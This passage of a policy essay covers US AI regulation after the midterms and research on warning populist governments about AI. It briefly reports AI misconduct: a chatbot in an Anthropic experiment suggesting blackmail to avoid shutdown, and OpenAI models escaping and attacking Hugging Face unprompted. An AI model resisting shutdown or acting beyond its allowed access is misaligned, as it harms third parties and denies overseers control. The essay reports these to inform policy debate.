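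The new majority makes Congress much less likely to ban state AI laws without setting national standards. Preemption could still pass, since Democrats such as Trahan and Peters have been willing to trade some state power for national standards. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in early January unless it passes first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver AI rules.

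In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a stronger law in early 2027, with compulsory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. Hashim wrote this the morning after the election, when Democrats looked likely to hold 56 Senate seats and would have needed four Republicans to reach 60 votes. With 54 seats they would need six, which seems possible given how many Republican voters want testing.

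Getting Trump's signature is the bigger obstacle. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, and even the 261 House seats that Hashim thought possible would be 29 short. Hashim suggests that the defeat might lead Trump to replace his advisers and sign a bill he would once have rejected. But Trump called the danger a hoax only seven weeks before the election.

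If Trump signed such a law, his officials would run it for its first two years, choosing the testers, writing the detailed rules and deciding whether to fine anyone. Support from both parties should help the law survive, but the officials who first run it may not want it to work.

### The cost of a rule that is hard to change

In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned the use in food of any amount of an additive that causes cancer in people or animals. As chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces, the ban came to cover pesticide residues in some processed foods, even when the residues posed a negligible risk. Congress did not exempt pesticides until 1996, partly because few politicians wanted to vote to allow cancer-causing chemicals in food, even in harmless amounts.

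An AI law could become outdated much faster. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold Biden's order used. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a dangerous future model could fall below the threshold, while harmless ones might exceed it. A California agency must review the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them.

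Congress could require testing by statute and let an agency set the threshold above which a model must be tested. An agency can adjust a threshold much faster than Congress can, but an appointee who opposes testing could raise it until no model qualified. The law could guard against this by letting the agency lower the threshold alone but requiring a vote of Congress to raise it. Because raising it would be hard, developers of harmless models might have to pay for pointless tests for years if the agency set it too low.

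Weak rules can also be durable. If Congress permanently overrode state laws and put little in their place, safety advocates would probably need 60 senators to undo it. The three-year limit in the June draft would have avoided this by letting state laws apply again after it expired. A testing law could also have an end date, which would force Congress to reconsider it as the technology changed. But if that date fell within the first ten years, the law would need a new majority before support for it had much time to grow.

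## How to warn a populist government about a technology

Nobody can run the ideal test of how to warn a populist government, which would be to give many such governments the same warning in different ways and record what each one did. Advice therefore has to combine experiments on voters, most of them American, with a few cases in which a government listened or refused to. The experiments provide fairly good evidence about who should deliver a warning, weaker evidence about how to word it, and almost none about whether to deliver it in private or in public.

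### How far the earlier lessons carry over

AI differs from COVID-19, climate change and vaccines in four ways that affect how a populist government receives a warning. The vaccine warnings in the table are doctors' warnings about not getting vaccinated.

| Subject | Do experts agree? | Can people see the harm? | Who pays for precaution? | Do the people who warn sell the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
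| COVID-19 | Largely on the danger, less on lockdowns | Yes, within weeks | Almost everyone | No |
| Climate change | Yes, on the cause | Slowly, and it is hard to trace | Fossil fuel companies and their customers | Rarely |
| Vaccines | Yes | Mainly when outbreaks return | Parents, in time and worry | Manufacturers do, most doctors don't |
| AI | More on misuse than on loss of control | Hacking yes, catastrophe no | AI companies first | Often |

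About 97% of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, but there is no such consensus on whether AI could wipe out humanity. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5%. That is a frightening number, but about half of the researchers gave 5% or less. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity as a whole. So a minister who says that experts disagree about extinction is right. It seems wise to lead with dangers that most experts accept, such as AI-assisted hacking, though this is a judgment rather than a finding.

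The lesson about visible harm applies well to AI, as American officials' reaction to Mythos showed. But waiting for visible harm is a poor plan if the first serious loss of control might be irreversible. The nearest substitute for such harm is a demonstration in a secure laboratory.

The lesson about sacrifice applies less well to AI. Bolsonaro could object to lockdowns by asking what would become of the people selling biscuits on the beach, but a rule that companies must test their most powerful models costs a street vendor nothing. A populist therefore gives up less by accepting this warning, though that would change if someone proposed withdrawing a chatbot that voters use every day.

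The earlier cases are no guide to warnings from the people who sell the product. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared how American adults saw AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents saw AI scientists most negatively, largely because they doubted these scientists' prudence, but their views of AI scientists were less politicized than their views of climate scientists. Someone who warns about AI therefore starts with less trust than a climate scientist but has a smaller party divide to overcome.

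### Who should deliver the warning

*Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink, Chu and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on 1,480 Republicans early in the vaccination campaign. Some saw prominent Republicans, including Trump, endorse COVID-19 vaccines, some saw Democrats, including Biden, endorse them, and the rest saw no endorsement. Among the unvaccinated, those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic one and 5.7% higher than those who saw neither. The Republican endorsement seemed to work by changing what people thought Republican politicians wanted them to do. Republicans who saw the Democratic endorsement also became less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated. The experiment measured stated intentions, and some participants may not have followed through.

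Scientists can also damage their own standing by taking sides. The journal *Nature* endorsed Biden in October 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) describes surveying 4,260 Americans the following summer. A random half read about the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, a very large effect for one short message. When Zhang then offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, about 23% of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37% of those who had read about the design. The endorsement message also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, though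 much less.

The endorsement raised Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* only slightly, and there was little sign that it changed anyone's mind about the candidates. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure there had been one, so an organization with a neutral reputation would probably lose the most trust by endorsing a candidate. Zhang contrasts these results with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility.

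These experiments support choosing a messenger whom the leader's supporters already trust and arguing for policies without endorsing candidates. Applying this advice to AI takes some judgment, because the experiments concerned health and climate. Zhang questioned people only once, so the loss of trust may have faded afterward.

The people who build AI are the obvious choice to warn about it, but they don't persuade everyone. The research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to small groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions on a dial. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a gap of 1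 point in 2024, so the reason is not simply that Republicans distrust the companies more. Perhaps people who think well of a company find it harder to believe that its product is dangerous.

### Which messages people respond to

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that messages about jobs scored highest, followed by children, while those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

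This method ranks messages against each other but cannot measure whether any of them changed people's minds, and even the least compelling of the four may still worry people. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether headlines change people's views of AI risk in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, as some critics had feared. People remained more worried about the immediate harms throughout.

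A longer argument may persuade people more than a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and a starting median of 50% is hardly typical.

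Engagious found that the story of a real incident reached conservatives better than the executives' warnings did. In August 2026 it replaced those warnings in its script with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and dangers that earlier groups had dismissed as conjecture now seemed plausible. Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script, and the groups contained different people, so the story may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits what happened inside the government after Mythos.

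Security is the most promising frame for Republicans. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found more support among Republicans than Democrats for export controls on AI (72% vs. 61%), national-security testing of the most capable models (65% vs. 56%) and cybersecurity requirements for developers (71% vs. 65%). Democrats were more supportive of government-led safety standards (67% vs. 61%). The survey compared different policies rather than different wordings of one policy, so it is only indirect evidence about framing, but Seismic's results on weapons support the same conclusion. The conservatives in Engagious' groups also worried more about China than the liberals did, and accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation".

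Most of this research comes from groups that want stricter rules, and all of it records what people say. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, also looked at what people do. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and showed some of them a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement about jobs raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but it did not make people more willing to sign a petition. Optimistic and balanced statements made them slightly less willing. About 43% of respondents said they would sign one of the petitions on offer, but only about 3% did. The effects did not differ clearly by ideology. When the researchers questioned some of the same people about two months later, the effect on policy views had disappeared.

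*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 people. It found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behavior, such as signing real petitions. A campaign that picks its slogan from a survey may therefore pick one that people agree with but do not act on. Testing two slogans on a real petition would cost little more than a survey.

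### Quiet work, public campaigns and the courts

Nobody has tested the possible routes against each other, so advice about them rests on a few cases and a good deal of judgment.

Private work with officials worked best with Mythos, partly because no official had to admit publicly to having been wrong. But private agreements can also collapse out of public view, as the order on voluntary testing did for a while in May 2026. Voters had seen little of the negotiations, so they could not object.

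Public campaigns have worked better on legislators than on the president. Complaints from Bannon and others helped defeat the ban on state AI laws, whereas Amodei's public call for a slowdown drew six hostile posts from Trump within two days. A senator can change position quietly as one of 99 voting the same way, but a leader who presents himself as the sole protector of the people finds it harder to accept a correction in front of them.

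Courts can help only where there is a law to enforce. American doctors were able to block a new vaccine schedule in court because the law required the government to use a properly balanced committee. Federal law sets few rules about whom officials must consult on frontier models, so for now lawsuits about AI mostly seek compensation for harm or concern whether state laws are valid.

State governments offer more opportunity for warnings, partly because their legislators can gain support by acting on them. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, each of whom was given a description of a candidate whose party and position on AI were chosen at random. Candidates of both parties gained support, especially among their own party's voters, when they favored making AI companies liable for harm to children. Favoring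 limits on state AI laws made little difference to candidates' support among Republicans nationally, but reduced it among Republicans in the states that the survey covered in depth, most of all in Louisiana and Michigan. The Institute for Family Studies, which published the survey, opposes such limits, and people are not good at predicting their own votes, but the random assignment makes this better evidence than an ordinary poll.

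An expert who first warns officials in private can still go public later, but one who starts by denouncing them will struggle to get a meeting. Security researchers customarily tell a software maker about a flaw in private and say when they will publish it, often 90 days later. The deadline gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason not to ignore it. Someone who discovers a dangerous ability in an AI model could warn a government the same way, although the published version would have to leave out anything that helped an attacker.

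### Three strategies

The first strategy is to stay non-partisan and technical by publishing test results, briefing anyone who asks and supporting no party. Zhang's experiment is the best argument for it, because an organization that loses trust by taking sides may not be believed when it has an urgent warning. A testing group that one side regards as an enemy may also lose its access if that side wins the next election.

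Its weakness is that it gives politicians no reason to act. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to a subject, elites and institutions decide policy, and on AI they expect the technology lobby to win. The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that Americans ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue over the past year. Hashim, in Transformer, calls it "optimistic, if not naive" to count on enforceable technocratic solutions.

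The second strategy is to adopt populist language against AI companies, which would use existing anger. Toscano and Stone showed people anonymous quotations about AI. Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works "to install a rich and powerful elite" won 44% agreement, compared with 32% for the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. Pope Leo's milder call for the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment" won 60%. The quotations differ in much more than tone, so this doesn't prove that voters prefer moral appeals to attacks on billionaires. But it suggests that people warning about AI can criticize the companies without borrowing Hawley's style.

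The case against this strategy is that nobody controls whom the public gets angry at. Many AI safety researchers have worked for AI companies or share donors with them, so a movement against the AI elite could easily count them as part of it. jasmi.news describes a man throwing a firebomb at Altman's home in April 2026, and gunshots at the house of an Indiana councilman who had approved a data center. It does not blame warnings about AI for the violence but says people should expect it, especially in response to inflammatory rhetoric. The strategy also threatens accuracy, since a warner who chooses claims because they poll well will sooner or later choose a false one. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses Blue Rose's poll of using leading questions and false choices to find winning messages for Democrats, though ITIF is a think tank that usually opposes strict technology rules and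 has its own reasons to object.

The third strategy, an alliance with a faction inside the government, is the fastest when it works. Bessent and Wiles did more for oversight in 2026 than any outside campaign could have, and Pink's experiment implies that Republican voters would accept a warning from people like them more readily than from a scientist. The risk is that the faction loses, as Brazil's health minister Mandetta did. Allies also expect something in return, perhaps silence about the government's own use of AI, and their rivals may treat the warning as part of an internal feud. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which beliefs about AI's economic effects already tended to follow political divides in North America. Close alliances could deepen those divides.

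Different organizations should probably follow different strategies. A laboratory that tests models should stay technical, because officials of any party need to be able to trust its results. A campaign group is seen as less neutral, so it risks less by being political. But the organizations have to be actually separate, because Sacks already describes researchers, donors and campaigners as one "Doomer Industrial Complex", and common funding makes that easier to believe.

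### The turn to online creators

For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that this put people who shared the donors' concerns into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The spending did much less to reach the public, and some of the same groups now pay online video creators.

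ControlAI, a British campaign group, reached far more people by paying other creators than through its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single video that it paid another creator to make had 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a popular science program, had 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, California, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, including one who had previously made videos about books, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time concerned AI's effects on society.

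This will probably work better than another report, partly because creators lack the titles and institutional ties that populists resent. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research going back to the 1940s which found that people take political cues from trusted members of their own communities. One of the Berkeley fellows, Janet Oganah, talks about AI and jobs to an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people of African descent, who might otherwise never hear from AI safety groups.

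Creators depend on clicks, however. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video got few views until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and then it reached 10 million. A viewer who reads only the title will not learn that this was a laboratory test, and titles like that are easy for a president to mock.

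The other difficulty is payment. Hank Green, who presented the sponsored science episode, says he leans toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, and he also interviews people who disagree with him. That independence makes him more credible than a spokesman, but people who dislike the message can still call any sponsored video propaganda, even when the creator discloses the sponsor and believes what he says. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI and civil rights, says heavy spending on both sides has polarized the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it.

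View counts measure how many people clicked on a video, but not how many believed what they heard or told a politician about it. The groups could find out by showing a video to a random part of an audience and surveying the whole audience a month later.

### One warning for three audiences

Suppose a researcher wants to warn people about models that can break into computer systems. The facts are the same for everyone. The best models can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The researcher wants outside experts to test such models during training and companies to report escapes at once. The wording in this table is invented.

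| Audience | What the researcher might say |
|---|---|
| A national security official | "The next models may find flaws in the software your department runs. One company's models have already got out during testing. Have your own staff test the next one before it leaves the laboratory, and insist on hearing about any escape within a day." |
| Listeners to a conservative podcast | "In July an AI got loose from the company that built it and hacked another company. Nobody told it to. Next time it could be your bank or the county hospital. Somebody besides the company should check these things first, as we do with airplanes." |
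| A union meeting | "One of the richest AI companies lost control of its own models in July, and somebody else got hacked. The people who profit decide by themselves how to test. They should pay for outside inspectors, and for any damage their models do." |

Officials don't have to take their version of the warning on trust, because their own staff can check the claim, as the NSA's staff did with Mythos. This version leaves out the wider worry that people could permanently lose control of AI, and presents an escape as a fault in one company's security. Unlike the other versions, it also risks making a government want such a model, by showing how good the model is at hacking. Trump has already told the national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

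For the podcast, the researcher leads with a real incident and asks for a specific check, and Engagious' groups offer some support for both choices. Mentioning the bank and the hospital rests on a judgment about what listeners care about. The comparison with airplanes makes the tests sound more reliable than they are, since engineers know far more about why airplanes crash than about why models misbehave. A listener may well reply that China will not inspect anything. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most American voters would choose stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead, but Republicans were more opposed to regulation than others. The researcher needs an answer ready, perhaps that a model its makers can't control is no use against China.

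The union version puts the cost on the companies, which would bear most of it, and suits people who already distrust them. Its omission is the most serious of the three because a listener could conclude that greed is the only problem and that a publicly owned laboratory would be safe, although a model could escape from one just as easily. Adding one sentence would fix this: "Nobody, including the government, yet knows how to guarantee control of these systems."

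Nobody has tested this exact wording. The researcher should assume that each audience will hear what the other two were told, because podcasts are public and officials leak. The versions can differ in emphasis, but each must still be true when the other audiences hear it. None of them includes a probability. If somebody asks for one, the honest reply is that no reliable figure exists for this kind of attack. The 5% from the researchers' survey is no substitute, because it refers to outcomes such as extinction.
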